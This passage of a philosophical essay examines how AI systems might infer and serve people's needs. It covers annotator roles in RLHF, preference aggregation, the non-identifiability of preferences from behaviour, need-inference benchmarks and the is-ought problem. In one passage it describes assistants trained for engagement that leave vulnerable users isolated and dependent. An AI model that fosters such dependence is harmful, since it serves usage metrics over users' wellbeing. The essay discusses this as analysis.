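| Choosing annotators | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| Instructing them | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true, given what they know | Ask what most people would think | Ask what the system should be allowed to do |
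| Checking their answers | Compare them with the designers' answers and with each other | Compare them with each other | Do not treat disagreement as error | Do not treat disagreement as error |
| Combining them | Majority | Usually majority | Keep the percentages | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority |

Suppose seven out of ten annotators call a joke offensive. If they are standing in for the designers, the other three have probably misjudged what the designers want, and developers can record the joke as offensive. If they are a sample of the community, about 70% of people would be offended, and recording only "offensive" discards most of that information. If their role is to decide what counts as offensive, the vote settles the matter, provided that majority rule is fair. It may not be fair if the joke is about a minority and the three belong to a group the majority usually targets.

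Condorcet's jury theorem gives some mathematical support to majority voting on factual questions. If five annotators each judge independently and are right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 32%. Adding more annotators therefore makes the majority less accurate when most of them tend to miss the harm in question.

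### What developers did in 2022

Coyne uses the three models to classify some of the papers that established RLHF, and counts *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as extension. The paper describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how often the contractors agreed with them, and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and did not claim that they, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were the right people to ask.

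In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classifies the workers' judgements as evidence. When choosing between two responses, the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be close to failure on the extension model, but it is harder to interpret on the evidence model, because the researchers might be the ones who were wrong. But the workers also often preferred responses with broken web links, which suggests that they were not checking very much.

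Coyne's example of authority is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a method for classifying online comments. Its software predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new comment. Whoever runs the classifier picks a jury, for instance six men and six women, and the software combines their predicted votes. When 18 online community moderators chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implicitly did, and this changed 14% of the classifications.

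This is the least convincing of Coyne's classifications. The moderators picked the jurors rather than drawing them at random, and some may have wanted people who are often harassed because they recognise harassment better, which is a reason to treat the jurors' judgements as evidence. The jurors also never saw the comments, so their votes were predicted. A predicted vote is evidence of how somebody would vote, and a parliament that replaced its members' votes with predictions would lose some of its authority even if the predictions were accurate.

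Coyne identifies three ways developers go wrong by confusing the roles. The first is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. For example, developers might ask annotators for their community's standards and then drop the annotators who disagree with the developers. Coyne finds a minor case at Anthropic, where a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' independent judgement. However, Bai and colleagues say in their account of recruitment that they set up the channel to make sure workers were fairly paid and could report problems, so the example may be weaker than it looks.

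Fragmentation happens when instructions do not make clear whose standard to apply. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One contractor might apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third her neighbours' views. The reward model would then combine answers to different questions. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that some have no stable preference to report.

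In misattribution, developers describe one role for people's judgements in public and use another in practice. A company might announce that representatives of the public had decided how its model should behave, after removing everyone who disagreed with the company. It would then seem to share responsibility for the results while keeping nearly all the control.

### Matching the role to the question

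Coyne would choose the annotators' role according to what makes an answer correct. Annotators should give evidence about the facts when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. They should give evidence about a community's views when the answer depends on those views, such as whether a word is offensive. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, developers should not use the evidence model. They should instead use extension for matters that are the company's own business, such as a chatbot's tone, and authority for decisions that ought to be democratic.

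The rule works well for some needs. A diabetic needs insulin whatever anyone thinks, so developers should ask doctors. A man may need a dark suit for a funeral only because the other mourners expect one, so developers should find out what people there expect. Other needs are contested. Braybrooke lists sexual activity as a basic need, and many people would disagree. Neither medicine nor a survey can settle whether an assistant should treat a lonely user's request for erotic conversation as expressing a need. The developer could openly follow its own policy, or ask a representative panel and accept the result.

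Mara's need for company raises all three kinds of question. Whether isolation is damaging her health is a question of fact. How much company people around her consider normal is a question of community opinion. Reasonable people disagree about whether an assistant should raise the subject with users who have not asked. Coyne recommends separating such questions and using a different process for each, but someone then has to decide how much weight each answer gets.

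The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about which kind of question they face. In the town where nobody expects girls to learn to read, a survey would accurately show that, by local standards, girls do not need to. Developers should run the survey only if local standards determine whether literacy is a need. Wiggins would say that a vital need is independent of opinion, while for Harsanyi what is good for Mara depends only on her own preferences. Coyne accepts that choosing a role is "effectively a metaethical question". Developers who want to let people decide must therefore already have a view about which matters people can decide.

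### Standards in place of preferences

Coyne asks what people's preferences are for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim at preferences at all. They reject four assumptions they find throughout the field: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences, and that it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their preferences added together.

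Their main argument is that people construct preferences out of values and reasons. Mara may prefer working on her book to seeing her friends because she cares about the book and expects the friends to be there next year. If one of them says he is emigrating, her preference may change although her values have not. A system that has only her ranking of the options cannot predict this change, because the ranking leaves out her reasons. Sometimes she may have no ranking because her values are too hard to compare, but a numerical utility function always supplies one.

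Adding up different people's preferences brings further problems. The usual argument for doing so is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Assume that everyone has the same beliefs, that each person's preferences and the system's obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

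The theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose option x is worth 10 to Mara and 0 to her sister, while y is worth 4 to Mara and 5 to her sister. With equal weights, x wins by 10 to 9. But doubling the sister's figures gives numbers that represent the same preferences, and y then wins by 14 to 10. Someone has to decide how to compare the two women, because their preferences don't determine the comparison.

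Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe RLHF. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two responses may want neither. She is judging both by a standard, and the model can learn that standard from her choice. They propose making such standards the explicit target and fitting them to the system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what a person wants, leave hard choices to her, support the values behind her requests without manipulating her, and refuse to harm others. On this view, Mara's assistant has to know how a good assistant behaves towards someone who has chosen a year alone, but not whether that choice is best for her.

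The people affected should negotiate these standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers might be a reasonable way to measure enjoyment, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be entitled to a veto. When people cannot reach an agreement, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or let each group run its own system if the effects on others are small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm outsiders, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

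Their position combines the two readings. They treat preferences as evidence of people's values, or "proxies" for them, but they think that standards for AI get their force from fair agreement, so that agreement partly constitutes those standards. The role of agreement is clearest when people have actually agreed. When the agreement is hypothetical, nobody has decided anything, and someone has to work out which objections would be reasonable. "I need it to live" is among the strongest objections anyone can make. We can then ask whether reasonable people's acceptance would give the need its weight or only recognise weight it already had.

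### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument from AI systems to the companies and markets around them. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, then revenue for investors. In one example, developers train an assistant to be as engaging as possible, and vulnerable users become isolated and emotionally dependent on it. As with Mara's nightly visits, how much they use it does not show whether it is good for them. Written principles are also too vague to prevent this. A student who asks for help with a take-home exam could get the answers, a refusal, or an explanation of the ideas, and any of these could be justified under an instruction to "be helpful".

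Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what a system may count as a value without listing the values people should have. Developers can apply four kinds of restriction. They can exclude things that people want only as a means, such as wealth. They can require a connection to real life, for instance that a community actually follows a norm. They can test whether a value holds up from different standpoints or whether people could justify it to each other. Or they can ask whether a value improves on another, perhaps by addressing something the other left out.

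Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had already tried a method of this kind in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something you value. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive questions, including how a model should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

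About 89% of participants thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank highest. Values held by women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts. The result is encouraging and fits Coyne's suggestion that evidence and authority can work together, as when we accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors were randomly chosen. But the study covers three questions in one country, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

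The method may also be less neutral than it appears. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with criteria such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. The interview may have uncovered what they cared about all along. But some believers care about the command itself, and an interview format that turns it into something else replaces their judgement with a different one. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

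### Who may decide about another person's needs

A system that had studied Mara long enough might know better than she does whether she needs company. David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. But he thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the expert's claim to it.

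The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to defending democracy by assuming it. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority, but that robust enough expertise is often unavailable on complex political questions. This seems right for policies about needs, since most people would let toxicologists set the limit for lead in drinking water, but nobody has comparable expertise in how much solitude is good for novelists.

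Even perfect expertise would not give anyone authority over Mara's own choices. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we let competent people make decisions we think are bad for them. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we do so because people usually know their own interests best. But we also respect the decision of a man who refuses treatment he knows he needs because he believes others need it more. He is not aiming at his own well-being, so by Hausman's conditions his refusal is not evidence that the treatment would be bad for him. Dworkin thinks we respect such decisions because they let people shape their lives by their own values.

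On this account, people lose the right to make new decisions of this kind if they lose the general capacity to direct their lives, as in serious dementia, but their earlier decisions still bind others. Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. If he pleads for one while competent, his plea overrides the document, but if he asks for one only because an accident has temporarily deranged him, giving it to him violates his autonomy. By the same reasoning, if Mara decides in January to spend the year alone and asks for company one night in June, the assistant should respond to her June request.

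The man who refuses treatment still needs it, because he has authority over what his doctors may do to him but not over the facts about his body. Authority therefore helps us infer what others ought to do from what is good for a person, but it does not help us infer what is good for them from what they need. A decision can create a need only where nothing else settles whether something is needed. If a representative panel decides that a public subsidy will cover home internet access as a need, it becomes a need under that scheme, much as votes make someone mayor. But if isolation is damaging Mara's health, a panel cannot make it harmless by voting that she does not need company.

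## Whether needs can be read from behaviour

Both readings assume that somebody has identified the need correctly. If Mara's late conversations come from insomnia rather than loneliness, they are neither a reason to keep her company nor evidence that more company would improve her life. Philosophers can stipulate that a diabetic needs insulin and argue from there, but an AI system has to infer the need from a record of what someone did and said.

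### How people know what they need

McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that nobody can literally feel a need, though people often say they feel the need for a drink or a rest. When Al sees a pub on a long country walk and says he needs a drink, he feels thirst, not the need itself. If he has taken a medicine that he knows causes thirst, he can feel just as thirsty and rightly conclude that he doesn't need a drink. A need can also exist without any feeling, as a tree's need for water does.

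Anyone who feels pain is in pain, but a need has to be inferred. McLeod compares needs to medical conditions, which have signs that a doctor observes and symptoms that a patient reports. We infer the need from these, using general knowledge of what happens to living things when they lack something. For example, we know that roses do badly without water, and the best explanation is that they cannot flourish without it. Bea, who reaches for her oxygen as soon as she is short of breath, may not seem to infer anything, but her quick judgement depends on medical knowledge that she or somebody else once reached by inference.

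A symptom can also show that a person needs something without showing what. Recurrent knee pain might call for painkillers, exercises or surgery, and the patient cannot tell which from the pain. If Mara said she felt lonely, the assistant would have good evidence that something was wrong, but she might need a close friend, a job with colleagues or treatment for depression.

McLeod limits his argument to needs that people have as living things, and it is less convincing for psychological needs. Thirst is mainly a warning of harm to come, whereas loneliness is unpleasant enough to be part of the harm. Someone who feels lonely every night is already worse off in one way, whatever the cause. But she still has to work out what would relieve the loneliness, and a friend may see this before she does.

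### What would count as evidence of an unmet need

According to Shaw's *Needs as Causes* (2024), when we infer that Tom needs to drink water, we infer that he will avoid harm only if he drinks. This fact about necessity is not a cause in the way that a rock hitting a window is, but it can still belong in a causal explanation, as when aid workers say that people die because they need dialysis and can't get it. One test of whether an unmet need explains a harm is whether meeting the need would have prevented the harm. If Tom dies but would have lived had he drunk some water, his unmet need helps to explain his death.

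This test suggests looking for three things: that Mara is worse off in some way, that she lacks company, and that company would make her better off. Her conversations might be evidence of the first two. The third is about how her life would go if she had company, which her logs don't record. Zhao and colleagues had to run a randomised trial to find out whether giving up AI assistants would make people less lonely. Even a successful trial leaves some doubt about what a person needs. If a week of visits from her sister cheered Mara up, a dog or more sleep might have helped as much.

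Shaw also points out that people can need things they already have. In another example, Tom has a respiratory condition and needs his breathing aid even while he is using it. A system that looked only for what people lack would miss needs like this. If Mara had not been lonely lately, it might infer that she did not need company and suggest that she drop the weekly dinner with friends that kept her from being lonely.

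Knowing that someone is vulnerable is not enough either. Shaw imagines a simple aquatic organism, Nemo, that will soon die if its water is acidic or alkaline. Someone who knows only that Nemo is vulnerable knows that it could come to harm, but not how to prevent it. Likewise, a system that labels Mara "vulnerable" still has to find out what would protect her.

### Mistaking a satisfier for the need

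People's behaviour mostly shows them pursuing satisfiers, not the needs they meet by doing so. Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, note that we can observe a satisfier, such as a meal or a talk with a friend, but have to infer the need behind it. A system watching someone may therefore conclude that she is meeting a particular need when she would say she is doing something else.

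Suppose a man buys an energy drink at three o'clock every afternoon. A shopping assistant that records a need for energy drinks will offer him a larger pack at a discount. If he is short of sleep, the extra caffeine may keep him awake at night, and he will buy more cans the next day. The assistant then predicts his purchases more accurately while serving him worse. Mara's assistant could make the same mistake by becoming livelier at midnight. She would then be too tired to see her friends at the weekend and have more reason to talk to it.

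The topic of a user's message can also be a poor guide to the need behind it. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) tests how emotional-support assistants choose which memories of a user to bring up. A common method is to retrieve the memory closest in meaning to the user's latest message. *ENPMR-Bench* reports that when users had a need for love and belonging, this method often retrieved memories of goals or highlights instead of relationships. Several models for comparing meanings made the same mistakes.

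### Many goals fit the same behaviour

More observation does not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. To learn what she wants, it must divide her behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the scores from R into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. If π is her behaviour, a pair fits when

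p(R) = π

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Suppose Mara makes only two choices. At midnight she talks to the assistant instead of sleeping, and on Sundays she phones her sister instead of watching television. The first three planner-reward pairs in the table are adapted from Armstrong and Mindermann, and the fourth is closer to what a friend might say about her.

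| What Mara wants | How she decides | How a system would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she does scores 1, anything else 0 | She picks the highest score | Leave everything as it is |
| Whatever she does scores −1, anything else 0 | She picks the lowest score | Stop her doing either |
| Everything scores 0 | She does these things whatever the scores are | It makes no difference |
| Sleep at midnight and her sister on Sundays score 1, anything else 0 | She chooses well by day and badly when tired | Help her get to bed |

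All four pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not help to choose between them.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

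1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can produce any of the first three pairs with a few more lines, such as "score 1 for whatever she does".
3. The first three pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
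4. A realistic pair also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are, which the behaviour does not settle. So it is longer.

If a description of everything Mara would do takes 1,000 lines (these figures are invented), the first three pairs might take 1,010 lines each and the realistic pair 1,300. A system biased towards short descriptions would choose one of the first three.

We cannot use simplicity to tell the realistic pair from its opposite either. If we reverse both the scores and the way Mara uses them, her behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. On the reversed account, she wants to stay up and avoid her sister, and Sundays are when she goes wrong.

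Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the simple pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer the fourth step as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about what is rational, and that individuals change their minds about it when they hear an argument. These observations are good evidence that judgements of rationality contain much information that is not in the behaviour itself.

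Their poker example shows how one choice can fit two aims that are opposites in the hand being played. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She stays in the hand. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does hold them. We could tell the two aims apart if we could read the procedure in her head and knew what each part of it stood for.

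People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible decision. Most of us would assume, for instance, that Mara's choices when she is rested are a better guide to what she wants than her choices at midnight. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody could derive it from her behaviour alone.

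The result applies to preferences whether they constitute what is good for Mara or are only evidence of it. It is less of a problem for needs, because some evidence of needs, such as the state of a scurvy patient's gums, does not come from choices. A system that can find out about people's health and circumstances as well as their choices can sometimes identify a need without solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. But it still has to make a normative assumption about what counts as harm.

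### Adding assumptions and data

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by making assumptions about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe methods that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. These methods can correct only for the biases their designers thought of. Another method starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, apart from random errors, and then adjusts that assumption to fit their behaviour.

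Others give the system more information. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it immediately empties her current account, leaving her with overdraft fees. With information about how she expected it to pay, the chatbot could have inferred what else she wanted.

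Sikes and Sreedharan tested this idea on 500 artificial planning problems in five domains, such as stacking blocks and directing rovers. Each language model saw some of a simulated person's goals, her intended plan and her mistaken beliefs about the situation, and had to identify her remaining goals. Sikes and Sreedharan assumed that everything the person wanted was part of the outcome she expected, which rules out most of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange pairs. Even so, the results varied widely. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover problems and found all of them in 56% of those problems. Gemma-4-26B found 30% in the satellite problems and found all of them in 8%. None of the models asked questions unless told to. Telling them to ask greatly improved the results in some domains, although the questions were answered by another language model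 that knew the goals, not by a person.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a way to train assistants to ask clarifying questions. The researchers take a detailed description of an image, delete some of the details, and reward the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user, who may run out of patience. Since the researchers know what they deleted, they can check the assistant's answer. But the method assumes that the user already has a complete wish and has only left part of it out.

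### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators always have a preference to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people, asked the same political questions months apart, answered almost at random. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

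Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time, and from measurement artefacts, which come from misreading the task. RLHF usually takes ratings to be stable attitudes, the fourth category. The researchers looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs did (36%). Coyne warned developers against treating disagreement between annotators as error, but these differences are between ratings by the same annotator.

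One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third rated one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 for harm and another, worded differently, as 0.

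In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because all 44 cases were already inconsistent, these figures do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. An annotator might have a real standard for greetings that shifts because she compares each one with other replies she has just read.

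Their evidence about the consequences is stronger. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more consistent than average rated content about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Inconsistent ratings therefore did not simply cancel out, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better model, and these more lenient annotators might sometimes have been right.

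The usual training method cannot distinguish someone who has no view and picks at random between two responses from someone who has compared them carefully and found them equally good. Both will choose each response about half the time, and the reward model will learn to give the responses equal scores.

On the evidential reading, non-attitudes are noise. If a person was equally likely to give an answer whichever response was better, that answer is no evidence about which was better, and developers can discard it if they can identify it. More ratings will help if the errors are random, but not if they lean in one direction, as they seem to in PluriHarms.

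A preference theorist has a harder problem. If the annotator has no preference between two greetings, and things are good for her because they satisfy her preferences, then neither greeting is better for her in that respect, and the reward model has learned a value that does not exist. The theorist can reply that the relevant preference is the one she would form with good information and some thought. This may work in the reactor case, where careful reading should bring the two ratings together. It works less well in the celebrity case if she would form one preference after thinking about balance and another after thinking about evasiveness, and nothing makes either preference the right one. Someone who thinks needs create obligations can largely ignore the problem, since people's needs do not depend on how they answer questions.

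### Preferences that form during the conversation

When people shop, they can often find that they have no view yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price and neckline. Participants who could not answer could ask for examples or an explanation, and every participant did so at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. These results show that help gets people to answer, but not whether they would give the same answer a month later.

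Saracay and colleagues then tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who started out aware of only a few of their preferences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to talk to the shopper for five turns and let her choose from its recommendations, she chose the right item only 27.6% of the time, and no model exceeded 56% on this test. The failures came mostly from how little the shoppers had learned about what they wanted, not from the models' searches.

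Saracay and colleagues say that people construct their preferences, but scoring their test requires a correct answer, so each simulated shopper has a target item from the start and gradually becomes aware of its features. The scoring therefore treats the preference as if it already existed. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that form only when the assistant brings up relevant information, so asking about them directly doesn't reveal them. A tester can decide in advance what a simulated user will come to want, but what a real user ends up wanting may depend on which information the assistant chooses to mention.

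### Needs-aware AI

Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, propose that developers aim at needs instead of whatever people happen to want. They warn that "need" is a powerful word because it rules out alternatives. Someone who says "I need coffee" implies that nothing else will do. Whoever decides what other people need can rule out alternatives for them, so an AI system that determines a patient's needs has much more power than one that only offers treatment options. Watkins and Human want developers to define needs precisely and measure them, so that a system can check whether it has met them.

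Human and Watkins do not say how to do this. The questions they leave open include how to measure needs, how to rank them and how to tell when a need has been satisfied. By measuring needs, they mean making knowledge about them explicit enough for a system to use, not necessarily in numbers. They add that researchers have no agreed definition of "need", and that health care alone has at least five interpretations of the term. They also reject the assumption that developers can reliably recognise other people's needs by talking to them or watching them. They say this approach failed when development economists tried it in the poorest countries.

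The choice of definition would change what a system records. Human and Watkins describe a need as something necessary for a person's well-being or functioning, which is close to Wiggins's view. Watkins and Human mention, as an example of a more robust definition, defining needs as gaps between what people want to achieve and what they have achieved so far. Under that definition, a need disappears once it is met, so Tom would not need the breathing aid he is using. It also makes needs depend on what people want, which is the confusion the proposal is meant to avoid.

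### How well language models infer needs

Researchers who test whether models can infer needs have to decide the right answers themselves. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in 198 simulated dialogues, at 624 points where the user had implied a need without stating it. In one dialogue, a user who has finished planning an event installation mentions loading the car the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first.

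Qwen3.5-397B did best at inferring a need from a single detail early in the conversation, succeeding 72.9% of the time. It scored 17.0% when it had to offer something useful after the user said the task was finished, as in the packing example. GPT-5.5 scored highest on these later tests, at 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models scored below 20%.

Newer models may well do better, but the scores would still depend on who decides what the user needed. In *ProactBench*, GPT-5.4 decided this, since it both planned the dialogues and judged the replies. Harfi and colleagues also checked the results with a judge from another family of models. They found that people preferred replies written to meet the benchmark's standard in 80% of 144 comparisons, leaving out ties. That is good evidence that people like such replies, but people can like a reply that doesn't meet a need.

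*AURA* (2026) tests systems on 100 questions that each imply a second, unstated one. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free. A system that answered literally addressed the unstated need 22% of the time. One that could look things up but did not explicitly infer the user's intent reached 73%, and adding that inference raised the figure to 80%. In a further comparison, explicit inference helped by 16 percentage points when the prompt included worked examples, but by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points without them. Much of the benefit seems to come from examples that show the model what kinds of need to look for, which play a role similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

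Psychological needs are harder to check than needs for information or practical help. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored how well other models supported the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness in conversations with seven simulated people seeking help. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored best on autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on competence. Because the people were simulated, the scores show how GPT-5.4 judges such conversations, but not whether they would have met a real person's needs.

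Comparisons with human experts are less encouraging. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* compared chatbots' scores with a clinician's for problems with nutrition, mobility, breathing and money in patients with ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. The chatbots' scores were too inconsistent to be a reliable measure of what a patient needs. When the chatbots scored the same transcript twice, at least one of the four scores changed by more than two points, out of a possible four, in 20% of cases for Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and 80% for Gemini.

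Asking users whether a conversation helped does not settle what they needed either. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined replies to people seeking emotional support, including replies that endorsed the person's view or moral judgement of a situation, which could plausibly make a conflict worse. Most lay raters recognised only 60% of the cases that experts had confirmed. When the researchers gave the model a friend-like persona, it endorsed people's views more often, but the raters found it about as helpful as before.

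A better check would be to see what happens to people later. A developer could have its assistant suggest phoning a friend to a random half of the users who talk to it late at night, and a month later ask everyone who agreed to take part how they are. If the users who received the suggestion were less lonely, that would be evidence that people like Mara were missing company, though it would not show that Mara herself was.

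## Whether facts about needs can settle what ought to be done

Suppose that someone has identified a need correctly. John has a migraine, only a painkiller will relieve it, and his colleague has a tablet to spare. She seems to have a reason to give it to him. Written out, the argument is short:

1. John needs a painkiller.
2. His colleague can spare one.
3. So she has a reason to give it to him.

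The premises describe John and his colleague, but the conclusion is about what she should do. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what someone should do, and philosophers call this the is–ought problem. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that needs are appealing partly because they appear to connect facts to what ought to be done.

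The argument works once we add the premise that anyone who can easily relieve another person's pain has a reason to do so. Hardly anyone would deny this, so people rarely state it. The premise is easier to notice when it isn't enough, as when a second colleague also has a migraine and there is only one tablet. Both men need it equally, so we need a principle of fairness to choose between them.

Wiggins could reply that no premise was missing, because harm is already part of what "need" means. But that only makes the extra premise part of the word's meaning. If "harm" means something purely physical, such as a certain pattern of activity in John's nerves, then it is a plain fact that he needs the tablet, but someone still has to explain why that pattern matters. If "harm" means being made worse off, then anyone who says that John needs the tablet has already judged what is good for him.

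### Learning ethics by watching people

Some AI researchers hope that a system could learn ethics from human behaviour. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object that this commits the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean drawing a normative conclusion, about what is right or good, from premises that contain nothing normative. In their example, someone argues that few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical. They also state the rule formally. For any argument with premises p and conclusion c,

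(c is normative, and c rests entirely on p) → p includes at least one normative premise

The condition that c "rests entirely on p" rules out a logical trick. If few people tell the truth, it follows that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. This argument is valid and its conclusion mentions ethics, but the premise supports only the first half of the conclusion. Once that half is true, we can put anything after "or".

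The word "values" makes the fallacy easy to commit. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) distinguishes what people see as desirable, which researchers can study by observation, from ethical principles, which observation alone cannot establish. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied with similar ones until Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved better because the pedestrians it observed kept politely to the right. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. Whoever chose which pedestrians it should learn from made an ethical choice that the wheelchair could not have made by observing them.

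Adding the premise that machines "ought to reflect observed human preferences and values" would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues think the premise is plainly unacceptable. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. In an earlier paper, they also call the premise self-defeating, since people do not want to have all the values they observe in others. Counting votes does not solve the problem either, because a majority can choose injustice, as Pennsylvania's legislators did in 1838 when they voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

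Developers could leave out the bad behaviour, but then whoever decides what is bad sets the standard. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers used the answers to estimate how strongly people in each region prefer, for example, saving a young person over an old one. The scenarios did not mention race. Leaving out racial bias made the results inaccurate as a description of a culture's preferences. If the aim was instead to find out what a car should do, the designers had no good reason to examine racial preferences and accept all the others without examination.

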